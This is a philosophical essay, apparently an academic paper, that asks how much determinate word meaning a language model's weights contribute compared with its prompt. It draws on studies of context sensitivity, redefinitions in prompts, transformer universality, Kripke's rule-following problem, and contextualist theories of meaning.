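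Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. A model passed this item only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. After further training on the task, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma passed 85 to 95 per cent of items. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers then found a single direction in the hidden state at the sixteenth layer that controlled which answer the model gave. With the instruction removed, they could set the hidden state to one value along this direction to get "London" and to another to get "Paris". This gave both correct answers for 83 per cent of items, and for 73 per cent in the version without the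 extra training.

So reading the false sentence does not erase the stored answer. It also does not change the meaning of "capital" or "France", because "Paris" and "London" conflict only as answers to the same question. The knob therefore controls what the model asserts.

One of their datasets is harder to classify. It contained sums such as (5 + 1)/2, preceded by a line such as "5 = 9". The stored answer is 3, while the answer implied by the line is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The most charitable reading of "5 = 9" is that the numeral "5" now stands for nine, because nobody could seriously claim that five is nine. The model would then have to carry this redefinition through a calculation. Performance fell sharply on these items. Minder and colleagues observe that models do better when they can copy the answer from the text than when they have to derive it.

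There is probably no single general knob that sets whether a model follows its context or its memory. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim the same and varied its authority, from "The grass is definitely purple" to an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. They found directions in the hidden states that encode this authority and swapped the values along them between matching prompts. The swaps reproduced between 30 and 68 per cent of the effect of authority on the answer, depending on the model, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. But directions learned from questions about colours closed only about 9 per cent of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57 per cent for directions learned on those questions. Findings about individual attention heads may generalize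 just as poorly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which heads that promoted the supplied answer and heads that promoted the stored one swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

A speaker's authority should matter much less for a stipulation than for a claim about grass, where it affects how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a customer needs no credentials to say "By 'Biscuit' I mean my cat."

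### Supplied word meanings

Two studies come close to a direct comparison, which would test the same models on both false facts and new word meanings. In one, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave models with 1 to 30 billion parameters false claims phrased in nineteen ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the more persuasive phrasings, and reports of what somebody's brother believes were among the less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, but Qwen models of all sizes mostly followed them.

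In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models that a familiar Mandarin noun had a new English meaning, for instance that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked them to translate sentences containing it. In each of the four families for which they tested two sizes, the larger model adopted the supplied meaning more often. Two of those families, Llama and Gemma, are the ones in which size had the opposite effect on false facts. This suggests that larger models distinguish between being told something false about France and being told how somebody uses a word. But larger models may just follow instructions better in translation prompts, and deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that varied facts and meanings in matched prompts.

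Translation is a good way to separate meaning from belief, because a translator who came to believe that programmers are a kind of apple would still translate the word as "programmer". Across all models and conditions, 75 per cent of the translations used only the supplied meaning. The rate was 64 per cent even when the sentence suited the old meaning, as a sentence about employment suits programmers, so the change often carried over to sentences where the new meaning made no sense. When both meanings suited the sentence, the rate was about 80 per cent. These results bear on F_W because changing one line of the input text changes how the same word is interpreted.

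The models were worse at keeping the old usage available. In one condition, the prompt told them to use what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, then gave the new meaning. They still used the new meaning in 60 per cent of translations, and seven of the nine models used it more than half the time. This figure may overstate the failure, because the line "X means Y" had no label, and a model could have taken it for information about ordinary Mandarin. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at ignoring the new meaning but made both Qwen models adopt it almost every time.

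When the line used the weaker wording that the word "may mean" apple, the models adopted the new meaning less often, at a rate of 57 per cent overall and 39 per cent in sentences that suited the old meaning. They seem to have treated the word as having two senses and chosen between them based on the sentence, as a reader does with "bat". They also adopted new meanings less often for common words than for rare ones, which fits the idea that training gives familiar meanings an initial advantage.

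When a model adopts a new meaning for a word, the word's old associations remain. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapts the Stroop task, in which people have trouble naming the colour of the ink when the word names another colour. The experimenters might define "doctor" as "forest" in a prompt and then test whether the model prefers "forest" to "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has few associations. The difference in the model's preference between the two prompts measures the influence of the familiar meaning. The experimenters could remove nearly all of this influence by replacing the hidden states at the defined word, at "forest" in the definition and at the later question.

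How much a supplied meaning displaces the old one depends heavily on the model. Given the same prompts, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model used only the supplied meaning in 25 per cent of translations, while Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model did so in 98 per cent.

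## The argument that the weights contribute little determinate meaning

If one line in a prompt can make a model translate the Mandarin word for "programmer" as "apple", perhaps the weights never gave the word much meaning to begin with. We can set this thought out as an argument:

1. For most words, some input text would give the word a quite different content.
2. If a word's content varies this freely with the input text, the weights do not fix it.
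3. What the weights do not fix, they do not make determinate.
4. Therefore the weights contribute little determinate meaning.

A word's meaning is *determinate* if there is a fact about what the word applies to, so rival interpretations are not equally good. The argument is a reconstruction, but some researchers come close to its starting point. David and Fomin conclude that a model's geometry for the days of the week is the one the context specifies, though they leave open whether the model builds that geometry from scratch or reconfigures a stored one.

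### Varying content and a fixed rule

The word "I" is a counterexample to the argument as it stands, because it shows that a word's content can vary freely without the word having little determinate meaning. The content of "I" changes with the speaker, but its meaning in English is determinate, since a single rule makes it refer to whoever is speaking. Likewise, the function F_W can stay the same while mapping one input text to a content about Monday and another to a content about Wednesday.

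A defender of the argument can reply that it claims only that the weights contribute little determinate meaning, not that they contribute none. No context makes "I" refer to a Tuesday or a smell, whereas "Monday" can become a name for Wednesday or, with a different prompt, for a kind of fruit. On this view, "Monday" is less like "I" than like the "x" of school algebra, which stands for whatever it is defined as in each problem. That rule is determinate too, but the problem supplies all of the meaning.

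The reply depends on what "contribute" means. The weights certainly contribute in the sense of making a difference, because different weights can respond to the same prompt differently. A rectangle's width contributes to its area in the same sense, since a wider rectangle of the same length is bigger. But someone who knows only that a rectangle is three metres wide knows nothing about its area, which could be any size depending on the length. The argument is interesting only if it claims that the weights do little to narrow down the meaning, so that someone who knew the weights but not the prompt would know little about what the words meant.

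Even so, the claim that some input text would give most words a quite different content needs care. A few changed answers are not enough to give a word a new content, and in experiments by Lepori and colleagues, open models picked up roles from random walks but mostly could make little use of them in a new task. The claim is safer for roles that a prompt states outright, though a stated definition depends on the meanings of the words in it.

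### Definitions that the model has to read

The system prompt line "From now on, 'Monday' means Wednesday" can work as intended only if the model already treats "Wednesday" as a name for the day after Tuesday and "means" as a word for introducing definitions. An earlier line could redefine "Wednesday", but the model would have to interpret that line too. However many definitions we add, some of the words in them must have a role that no definition in the prompt gave them. David and Fomin's scrambled weeks depended on words with such roles. Their prompts announced "the only valid order" in ordinary English, which would not have led a model to rearrange the days if it took "order" to mean a food order.

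This regress does not prevent any particular word from being redefined. One prompt can redefine "Monday" with the help of "Wednesday", and another can redefine "Wednesday" with the help of "Monday", but the two redefinitions cannot be made together, because each relies on the word that the other changes. The regress is therefore consistent with the claim that each word, taken singly, could have had a quite different content, but it rules out inferring from this that the weights contribute nothing.

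Suppose a single line in the prompt redefines every word at once, so that from then on each word has the meaning of the next word in the dictionary. If a model could follow this rule, no word would keep its old role. But the model would need the old meanings to read the rule and to keep applying it, because each word would now mean what the next one used to mean. The old meanings would still be there, assigned to different words.

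Redefinition by example is the harder case. A random walk through sixteen words contains no sentence for the model to understand, but a long enough walk gives each word new neighbours. Here the regress stops at a way of treating lists, which the weights fix, rather than at a vocabulary. I think the regress therefore shows that the weights must supply something before a prompt can have any effect, but it shows that this includes the meanings of words only in the case of stated definitions.

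### The cost of a new week

We can quantify the prompt's contribution in one case. David and Fomin checked the hidden states against all 5,040 possible orders of the seven days and found that the order stated in the prompt fitted best. Choosing one of these orders takes log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3 bits, where a *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

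Not all of the 12.3 bits matter. Working out which day comes after Monday requires the direction of the ring but not where the list started, which leaves 720 possibilities, or 9.5 bits. The comparison with hidden states also ignores direction, so it can distinguish only 360 rings, or 8.5 bits. If the prompt arranges the days as David and Fomin's three-level family tree, there are 630 possibilities (5,040 divided by eight, because swapping two siblings and their descendants changes nothing). That is 9.3 bits, plus the bits needed to specify a tree instead of a ring.

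These are tiny amounts. Plain text normally uses eight bits per letter, so the new order of the week would fit in the space of two letters. The weights supply everything else a model needs to answer "What is two days after Monday?", including what "after" means and that "two days after" means taking the step twice.

We can't say what share of the meaning the weights supply, because bits measure a choice from a list of alternatives, and nobody has a list of everything that "after" might have meant. The figure of 12.3 bits also assumes that the model starts with no preference among the orders. If its weights instead give the ordinary week a probability of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 equally among the other 5,039 orders, each of those has a probability of about one in five million, and selecting one takes 22.3 bits. The extra ten bits measure how strongly the weights favour the ordinary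 week. The "x" of algebra has no such preference for a prompt to overcome, so a word like "after" is not much like "x".

### One transformer for every computable function

There is a much stronger case for the view that a prompt can do anything. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer can compute every computable function if it receives a suitable prompt. A function is *computable* if some step-by-step procedure yields its value for each input. Let Γ be the transformer, φ the function, π_φ the prompt for that function and x the input. Then

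readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here "tokenize" converts the input into Γ's alphabet, the dot appends it to the prompt, "generate" is the text Γ then generates, and "readout" extracts the answer from that text. The transformer is the same for every function, and each function has one prompt for all inputs.

Γ works by running programs. Its programs use two tapes, which are endless rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, with a pointer at one cell of each tape. An instruction can move a pointer one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if a cell holds a certain digit, or halt. The prompt is simply the program, written out in an alphabet of 23 tokens. For instance, a program that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 needs six instructions:

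1. Move right.
2. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 5.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

(The first move is necessary because Qiu and colleagues store each digit in two cells and always put a 1 in the first, so that a stored 0 looks different from blank tape.) If the input is 1, the model carries out instructions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and leaves a 0 on the tape. It writes down each step as it goes, including the jump, which it records as a row of three plus signs because the target is three instructions ahead. This record is a *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes before its answer, and it is the model's only memory. To determine what a cell holds, Γ searches the record for an earlier step at which the pointer was in the same place.

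Qiu and colleagues rule out trivial ways of making the equation true. Γ can't have stored every function in advance, because Γ is finite and there are infinitely many functions. A prompt can't list all the answers either, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs.

Suppose that a word's role for a model is how the model's replies depend on what it reads. Any role that a programmer could write down as a procedure is a computable function, so some prompt makes Γ play it. This comes close to proving, for all words and all such roles, the claim that some input text would give a word a quite different content. It falls short because the theorem is about strings of symbols, and if Putnam is right about the two Oscars, no function on strings settles whether "water" refers to H2O or XYZ. But if a word's meaning is its role, Γ's weights seem to leave meaning entirely to the prompt.

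### How far Γ is from a model in use

Qiu and colleagues chose Γ's weights by hand rather than training them. Their proof assumes that every calculation is exact, that attention considers only the highest-scoring tokens, that the software always picks the most probable next token, and that the chain of thought can be as long as necessary. The chain has no upper limit, but a calculation that takes an ordinary machine t steps takes Γ at most about t log t tokens, up to a constant factor.

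Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that proofs of this kind describe a family of models rather than one model. Longer calculations require more digits of precision and a longer *context window*, the text that a model can read at once, but a model in use has a fixed amount of both. What happens when the text outgrows the window depends on the software around the model. If the software replaces older text with a summary, as some coding assistants do, the system can do no more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory, and cannot even check sums of arbitrary length. If the software reads from the front of the text and adds new tokens at the back, the system matches a machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input. If the system has an external memory that it can read and write, it can compute anything computable. So where prompts can make a system compute anything computable,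 that ability comes from the weights and the software together.

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions and confirm others. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one transformer with fixed rather than growing precision can compute any computable function from a description in its prompt, but only if the window is long enough.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Even with unlimited precision, training almost never produces a transformer that can do this if the model may use only a limited number of different chains of thought.

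Part of their proof seems to bear directly on redefinition. Take a text of n tokens and change one token other than the last. In a transformer with L layers, the effect on the model's scores for the next token is at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n

which goes to zero as n grows. Prompts that define "Monday" as Wednesday and as Thursday may differ in a single token, so in a long enough text the difference between them would fade away. But for a model with thirty layers the expression starts to fall only when n passes e²⁹, or about four trillion tokens. Below that length it rises, so it puts no useful limit on any prompt that people actually write.

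Trained models come closer to Γ than these results suggest. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a system that repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and moves forward one symbol. With 1,857 rules, this system can imitate any computer program. An automated search found a system prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 followed every rule correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reported the same result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules, using a prompt that contained copies of the whole rule set. Checking each rule once is enough, because a longer calculation only applies the same rules again.

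Lewandowski and colleagues then did this with models whose weights were random. Instead of using a system prompt, they trained two small networks as a codebook, one to translate the symbols into inputs for the model and one to translate its outputs back. Above a certain size, the random models also followed all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model more *programmable*, meaning it is easier to find a prompt that gets the desired result, but does not give the model its computing power.

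The codebook may contribute more to the random models' behavior than this conclusion allows. Random weights contain no information about the rules, and there was no prompt, so the information must have come from the codebook. Listing which of 249 symbols each of 1,857 rules produces could take up to about 15,000 bits. Either way, the result undermines the use of universality in the argument about meaning. The English sentence "'Monday' means Wednesday" changes how a trained model uses "Monday" but has no such effect on a random one. If both models are universal, universality can't show how much the weights contribute to the meaning of "Monday".

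### A universal machine's table

The same is true of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape and a table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, the table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A *universal* machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it. Its table alone doesn't show whether it will add numbers or sort names, because that depends on the description it reads.

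But the universal machine's table does fix a code that determines which patterns on the tape describe which machines. A universal machine with a different code may carry out another calculation on the same tape or produce rubbish. The weights of Γ contain no program, but they similarly determine what each prompt is a program for, and nothing is left indeterminate once the prompt is given.

A code also makes some programs shorter than others. With 23 tokens, there are about 10¹³⁶ prompts of a hundred tokens, but there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways of answering yes or no to each of the 512 strings of nine binary digits. Hundred-token prompts can therefore produce at most a tiny fraction of these ways of answering, and the weights determine which ones. Longer prompts can produce more, but a window of fixed length always leaves some out. So even Γ excludes almost every role when its prompts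 are limited in length.

For a trained model, it seems more useful to ask how long a prompt must be to give a word a particular role than whether such a prompt exists. "Monday" has its ordinary role without any prompting. One line can make it a name for Wednesday, but making it follow an eccentric timetable takes perhaps several pages. Two models could both be universal and still need prompts of very different lengths to produce the same roles.

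### Default contents

Perhaps the weights' contribution to a word is the content it has when the prompt is empty. A universal machine with a blank tape has no program to run, but a trained model already has a way of using "Monday" before it receives any prompt. Lepori and colleagues refer to words' "default, uncontextualized semantics".

But a model never uses a word without surrounding text. Even a question about what "Monday" means is input text. For many words, the surrounding text does much to determine the meaning. The word "branch" by itself might belong to a bank or a tree, so its default is at best a spread of probabilities over several meanings. (On some theories, the same is true of words in human languages.) It is also unclear why an empty prompt should have special authority. At the firm where staff call Wednesday "Monday", the prompt that explains the slang is the normal one,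 and a run without it would be a software fault.

The regress suggests a better reason for treating some contents as defaults. The line that makes "Monday" mean Wednesday relies on the usual role of "Wednesday", which doesn't rely on any such line. This dependence runs in one direction whichever prompt is more common. So we can call the pretrained meaning basic without assuming that a model ever runs without a context.

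Defaults also differ in strength. When David and Fomin gave no new order, the hidden states showed a clear ring for weekdays, months and the hours of the clock, but only a faint one for the signs of the zodiac. A prompt that rearranges the zodiac therefore has a weaker default to override. So the claim that the weights contribute little determinate meaning may be roughly true of some words, at least about their order, and false of others in the same model.

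### Plus and quus

A strong default still leaves open which uses of a word are correct. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this question in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had written that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule" (quoted in *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models.

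Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, so that the right answer is 125 rather than 5.

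We seem to have a reply for a language model that we don't have for you, because we can run the model on "68 + 57". If the software always picks the most probable token, the weights determine the output for every input text that fits the context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, a table of these outputs would have about 10 to the power of five million entries. It would be too large to print, but every entry is definite, including those for sums that nobody has ever asked for.

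The table covers only prompts that fit in the context window, so a function that departs from addition only for longer numbers agrees with every entry. More importantly, the table contains mistakes. Barman and colleagues report that models added almost perfectly up to the length of number they had seen in training, and that accuracy then collapsed. They tried six remedies from the literature, and although many extended the range, none removed the collapse. If "plus" meant whatever function the weights compute, it would mean something that agrees with addition for short numbers and differs from it for long ones. The sceptic's deviant function would then be the correct one, and the model would never have added wrongly. But we do say that it added wrongly, and the table doesn't contain the standard we use to judge that.

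The model may have the rule and merely lose its place, as people do in long sums. Barman and colleagues doubt this, because someone who had the rule should get worse gradually, not suddenly. But Qiao and colleagues found some evidence for it in an experiment on a different kind of difficulty. They gave three models expressions with up to thirty operations. When the software let a model do one operation at a time and stored the result, accuracy on the longest expressions was between 18 and 35 percentage points higher than when the model answered in one go. So at least some failures in long calculations come from losing track. But we can call them failures only if we have already decided that the model was supposed to be adding.

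The same is true when a prompt redefines a word. If the firm's assistant uses "Monday" to mean Wednesday in forty replies and then uses it in its ordinary sense in the forty-first, the weights and the input text do not settle whether the model made a mistake or the word changed its meaning. The staff will say the model made a mistake, and they are right, because the line in the prompt was meant to convey the firm's usage.

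According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own answer was that a use is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. They doubt that this helps with a model, which at test time is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. That is a fair description of testing, but a model in use does get corrected, since customers complain, staff rewrite the system prompt and developers retrain the model. *Machines of Meaning* instead treats rules as only models of the consistencies we observe in behaviour. I find it hard to see how a reply could break a rule on that view, since the forty-first reply is behaviour too.

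Kripke's argument supports the conclusion about weights better than any argument from redefinition does, because it applies even when the prompt redefines nothing. But it applies equally to people. We could use a complete record of Oscar's brain to predict his answer to every sum, including those he would get wrong, but the record would not establish which answers were wrong.

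## Theories on which words have no fixed meaning

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people have a fixed meaning for each word. They base this doubt on how much an ordinary word's contribution to meaning varies from one use to the next, not on a sceptical argument about rules. They don't conclude that people talk nonsense or misunderstand each other most of the time.

### Painted leaves

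The best-known case comes from the philosopher Charles Travis. Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She believes leaves should be green, so she paints them green. A friend who wants green leaves to decorate a stage asks whether she has any, and she says "The leaves are green. You can have those." That seems true. Then a botanist who studies the chemistry of green leaves asks for some, and Pia gives the same answer. This time her answer seems false, although the leaves and the paint are the same.

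Travis calls this *occasion-sensitivity*. A sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another, even when we know what its words mean in English and which things they refer to. According to *Just what is it that makes Travis's examples so different, so appealing?*, he takes it to be a pervasive feature of how we understand language. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, gives another example, "The Netherlands is flat", which is true if we are comparing countries and false if we are comparing the country with a snooker table.

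Words like "today" also vary with the occasion, but Kaplan's character for "today" is a rule to look for the date. English has no obvious rule to look for the purpose of a question about leaves. Grindrod calls the first kind of variation *saturation*, in which a word's meaning requires something from the context. The second is *modulation*, in which the context changes what a word contributes although its meaning does not require the change. *Contextualists* hold that modulation can affect any expression.

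If these theories are right, the deployment setting matters far more for language models than examples with "my branch" suggest. Suppose a garden shop's assistant has read a product page about a wreath of brown leaves sprayed green. Two customers ask "Are the leaves green?" and the model answers "Yes" to both. One wants a table decoration, and the other is a teacher who wants to extract chlorophyll in a lesson. If neither mentions this, the model computes the same hidden states for both, yet on Travis's view the reply to the first customer is true and the reply to the teacher is false. F_W can still return a different content for each customer. But no rule of English explains how F_W gets from the setting to the content, so assigning these contents only records our verdicts about the two replies.

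### Past uses instead of meanings

A contextualist can still say that "green" has a meaning, which each occasion adjusts. *Meaning eliminativism*, which Recanati (2004) considers in *Literal Meaning* as the most extreme form of contextualism, holds that words have no such meaning. Recanati's version draws on a 1986 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Hintzman. On this view, hearers remember earlier uses of a word and work out its sense on a new occasion from how similar the new case is to the remembered ones.

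Suppose Pia's listeners have heard "green" applied to painted front doors, limes and spinach. For somebody decorating a stage, the front doors are the best comparison, and the painted leaves resemble them, so the leaves count as green. For the botanist, the spinach is the best comparison, and the leaves don't count as green. The remembered uses are the same in both cases, but the occasion determines which similarities matter. A separate entry giving the meaning of "green" would add nothing to this explanation.

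Everything a language model's weights contain about "green" also comes from past uses, but the weights don't store those uses one by one. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers, so a passage about spinach usually leaves only a slight effect on how the model treats many words. A model reading examples in its input text is more like Hintzman's hearers. The attention heads that Gao and Gao traced, which copy the labels of matching examples, also find a sense by similarity to stored uses, although those uses are stored only until the conversation ends.

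The philosopher Agustín Rayo also defends a conception of language that does not rely on linguistic meanings, in *A Plea for Semantic Localism* (2011). Grindrod quotes his later suggestion that a speaker instead has a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images, encyclopaedic information and anecdotes attached to each expression.

The blog post *rayo on vague representation* (2010) discusses an earlier paper in which Rayo contrasts localism with globalism. A globalist thinks that "Susan lives in a blue house" divides all possible situations into those where it is true and those where it is false. A localist thinks it only has to divide the possibilities that matter in the conversation. A turquoise house counts as the blue one if the other houses on the street are white, but not if the house next door is navy blue. Neither speaker nor hearer needs a view about where blue ends. The localist also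 thinks that "blue" loses its use for a row of houses that shade from blue to green so gradually that adjacent houses look the same, because the row has no gap at which to divide it.

The same post objects that knowing when people can usefully say "Susan lives in a blue house" doesn't explain what that sentence contributes to longer ones, such as "If Susan lives in a blue house, she painted it herself." This is a serious difficulty, because speakers understand the longer sentence easily and a theory that covers only separate assertions doesn't explain how.

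Rayo's picture suits a language model in one respect, because a model has to produce a suitable next word in the conversation at hand, and that task doesn't require it to sort all possible houses into blue and not blue. Its weights also make no clear division between facts about the word "blue" and facts about houses. Rayo makes a more radical proposal than the store in the project summary *Agustin Rayo* (2009), published by the American Council of Learned Societies, which is to treat language use as decision-making instead of rule-following. If speakers decide case by case how to use a word, there may be no rule for Kripke's sceptic to ask about. A language model arguably makes no such decisions, though its software does select one token after another.

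### Elman's network without a dictionary

The psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman came to a similar view from experiments on reading. *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (Elman, 2009) describes one in which people read either "The journalist checked the spelling of his latest report" or the same sentence about a mechanic. In the mechanic's version, they slowed down just after "spelling", and recordings of brain activity showed a response to the unexpected word at "spelling". The instrument named in a sentence also matters, since readers expect scissors to cut paper and a saw to cut wood. The form of the verb matters too. People were quicker to name the word "arena" after reading "was skating", but not after "had skated". A wider story can override these expectations. Readers normally expect a shopper to save money and a lifeguard to save people, but not if they have just read about a disaster.

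To account for these results, a mental dictionary would have to list, under "save", every agent, instrument and situation that changes what readers expect. Elman thinks that list has no limit and no principled cutoff. He proposes that words have no dictionary entries and are instead cues to meaning, like the bones from which a palaeontologist reconstructs a dinosaur.

His model is a *simple recurrent network*, an older design than the transformer. It reads one word at a time and learns to predict the next. After each word, it computes a new hidden state from that word and the previous hidden state. For one unit of the network, we can write this as

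activation = σ(u + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A hidden unit's activation is σ(u + c), where u is the input from the current word, c is the input from the previous hidden state, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In an invented example, u is always 1.0 for "cuts". If "The surgeon" makes c 0.5, the activation is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If "The lumberjack" makes c −2.0, it is σ(−1.0), or about 0.27. The network therefore enters a different state at the same word, and it predicts different things for the surgeon and the lumberjack to cut.

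Elman's network stores knowledge about surgeons in the connections between its units, which all words share, and not in an entry for "cuts". A transformer does the same. The main difference is that Elman's network has to fit all its previous input into one hidden state.

Still, the experiments measure what readers expect next, and expecting a lumberjack to cut wood doesn't show that "cut" changes its meaning. A defender of dictionaries can say the word means the same throughout and we just know what lumberjacks do. Elman reports that the Oxford English Dictionary gives one sense for "cut" with an object, while WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists 41. Both are compatible with the same reading times, so the reading times don't settle which is right. Elman concedes that he cannot rule out a theory that keeps the lexicon and lets it interact quickly with other knowledge.

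### What a transformer keeps for each word

Elman's network does keep something constant for each word; "cuts", for example, always sends a 1.0. In a transformer, the constant is the word's row in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Grindrod assumes for the sake of argument that models interpret sentences, and asks what theory of meaning their design would then embody. He treats the rows, which he calls *token embeddings*, as standing meanings, and the hidden states that attention produces as the meanings words have on an occasion.

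A theory of meaning based on a language model's design would be contextualist. The attention stage changes practically every vector that passes through it, and nothing in the vector for "green" has to trigger the change. This is modulation, and the design sets no limit in advance on how much it can change a vector.

Grindrod denies that the theory is also eliminativist, even though training derives the table from a record of past uses. He argues that if the rows of the table don't count as meanings because they only summarise which words occur together, then the hidden states don't either, since they are vectors of the same kind. He also gives evidence that the rows carry information about meaning. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, the rows nearest to "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike". In some multilingual models, a word's nearest neighbours are often its translations.

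He concludes that transformers occupy a middle ground. *Radical contextualists* say that word meanings are never the right sort of thing to become part of what somebody says. Transformers don't fit this view, because the table and the hidden states have the same format. They don't fit the opposite view either, because a standing meaning almost never reaches the output unchanged.

The argument about format is the weakest step, because two things can share a format and have different roles, as a journey's start and destination do when both are given as coordinates. In Grindrod's own example, the nearest neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk". Speakers don't use "rock" to mean something between stone and music. The row for "rock" therefore looks more like a spread of possible senses, or a starting point from which later layers can reach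 either one, than like a sense that context modifies.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the table. Grindrod sets aside the feed-forward stages, which hold a large part of a model's weights and also change a word's vector. Many rows stand for pieces of words, and a rare word may have no row of its own. The whole function F_W, restricted to sentences that contain the word, includes the feed-forward stages and covers words without their own row. This function stays the same from one use of the word to the next, and the eliminativist has no reason to deny that.

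### Understanding new sentences and other people

The traditional reason for believing in fixed meanings is that we understand sentences we have never heard before. Stanley, who defends this view, gives the example "Some philosophers are from New York". Competent speakers know that it is true if six philosophers are from there and false if none are. He thinks they know this because they know what each word means and how to combine the meanings. If "philosophers" contributed something new each time, it would be hard to see how knowing the word could help anyone understand a new sentence.

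In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn stated the general requirement that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression that contains it. Elman recounts the reply of James McClelland and colleagues that a word exerts the same force each time, but the context exerts forces too. In the example of the surgeon and the lumberjack, the force is the 1.0 that "cuts" sends, and the result is 0.82 or 0.27. On this reply, understanding a new sentence requires a constant contribution and a regular way of combining it with the rest, but not a constant result. The network meets both requirements. This seems right, and Kaplan's "I" illustrates it. But it doesn't explain why the results are so orderly that we can usually predict them from a word's other uses. A network may learn that order, but its design doesn't guarantee it.

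Harris, in *Semantics without semantic content*, also gives up fixed contents while keeping the idea that sentence meanings are built from the meanings of their parts. On his account, the language system in the mind has no access to the non-linguistic context, and it assigns a sentence only a partial and defeasible constraint on what a speaker can use it to say. This can accommodate the painted leaves, since "The leaves are green" would leave open in which respect they are green. A transformer has no such isolated system, because attention mixes the words of a sentence with everything else in the input text from the first layer. So if Harris is right about people, models differ from them in this respect. Elman's results are some evidence against him, because readers' knowledge about mechanics affects their reading so early.

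The other objection, which Grindrod reports from Cappelen and Ernie Lepore's work in 2005, is that people could not communicate if radical contextualism were true. No two people share all their memories or surroundings, so a hearer would hardly ever arrive at what the speaker said. Cappelen and Lepore are *semantic minimalists*, who hold that each sentence has a minimal content common to all its uses and that speakers often convey more than this. On this view, Pia said the same thing twice but conveyed something different to the botanist. But a minimalist still has to say whether the common content is true of painted leaves, and either answer gives an odd result for one of Pia's two hearers.

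Rayo's example suggests that the objection's standard is too strict. Susan's visitor can find the house even if he would draw the edge of "blue" somewhere else. The example applies less well to a bank's terms and conditions, which have to mean the same to readers who will never meet. Lawyers write definitions into such documents, presumably because the meanings of ordinary words vary too much.

Chatbots communicate well enough with people, and their words depend on context throughout, but their success doesn't show that anyone could communicate without something fixed for each word. Grindrod says that a machine built on radical contextualist lines would count against Cappelen and Lepore if it gained some of the abilities that communication requires. He doesn't count transformers as such machines, because they keep a standing vector for each token. If the vector for "rock" can start out near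 both "boulder" and "punk", though, their success suggests that what stays constant need not be a sense that any speaker would recognise.

### The same argument about people

If these theorists are right, the argument that the weights contribute little determinate meaning applies to people as well. If a colleague tells Pia that their firm uses "Monday" for Wednesday, she will read the next email accordingly, and most of her other words could take on new meanings in the same way. If that showed that a model's weights contribute little determinate meaning, it would show the same about Pia's brain. The painted leaves are a stronger example, because nobody redefined "green".

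Anyone who wants the conclusion to hold only for models needs a premise about something other than context. The premise could be about experience, since Pia has seen green things, and Elman admits that his network lacks the knowledge of events that comes from living through them. This difference may be important, but it concerns where a word's meaning comes from, and it would matter just as much if meanings never varied. The premise could instead be about memory, since learning the firm's slang changes Pia's brain but not a model's weights. But that difference doesn't help in the leaves example, because Pia learned nothing about "green" between one friend's call and the next.

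A critic could also say that models give up familiar meanings much more easily than people do. The models that translated the Mandarin word for "programmer" as "apple", even in sentences about employment, are an example. But this is a claim about degree, and supporting it would require giving people the same instructions, since a person told to translate by a silly rule might also comply.

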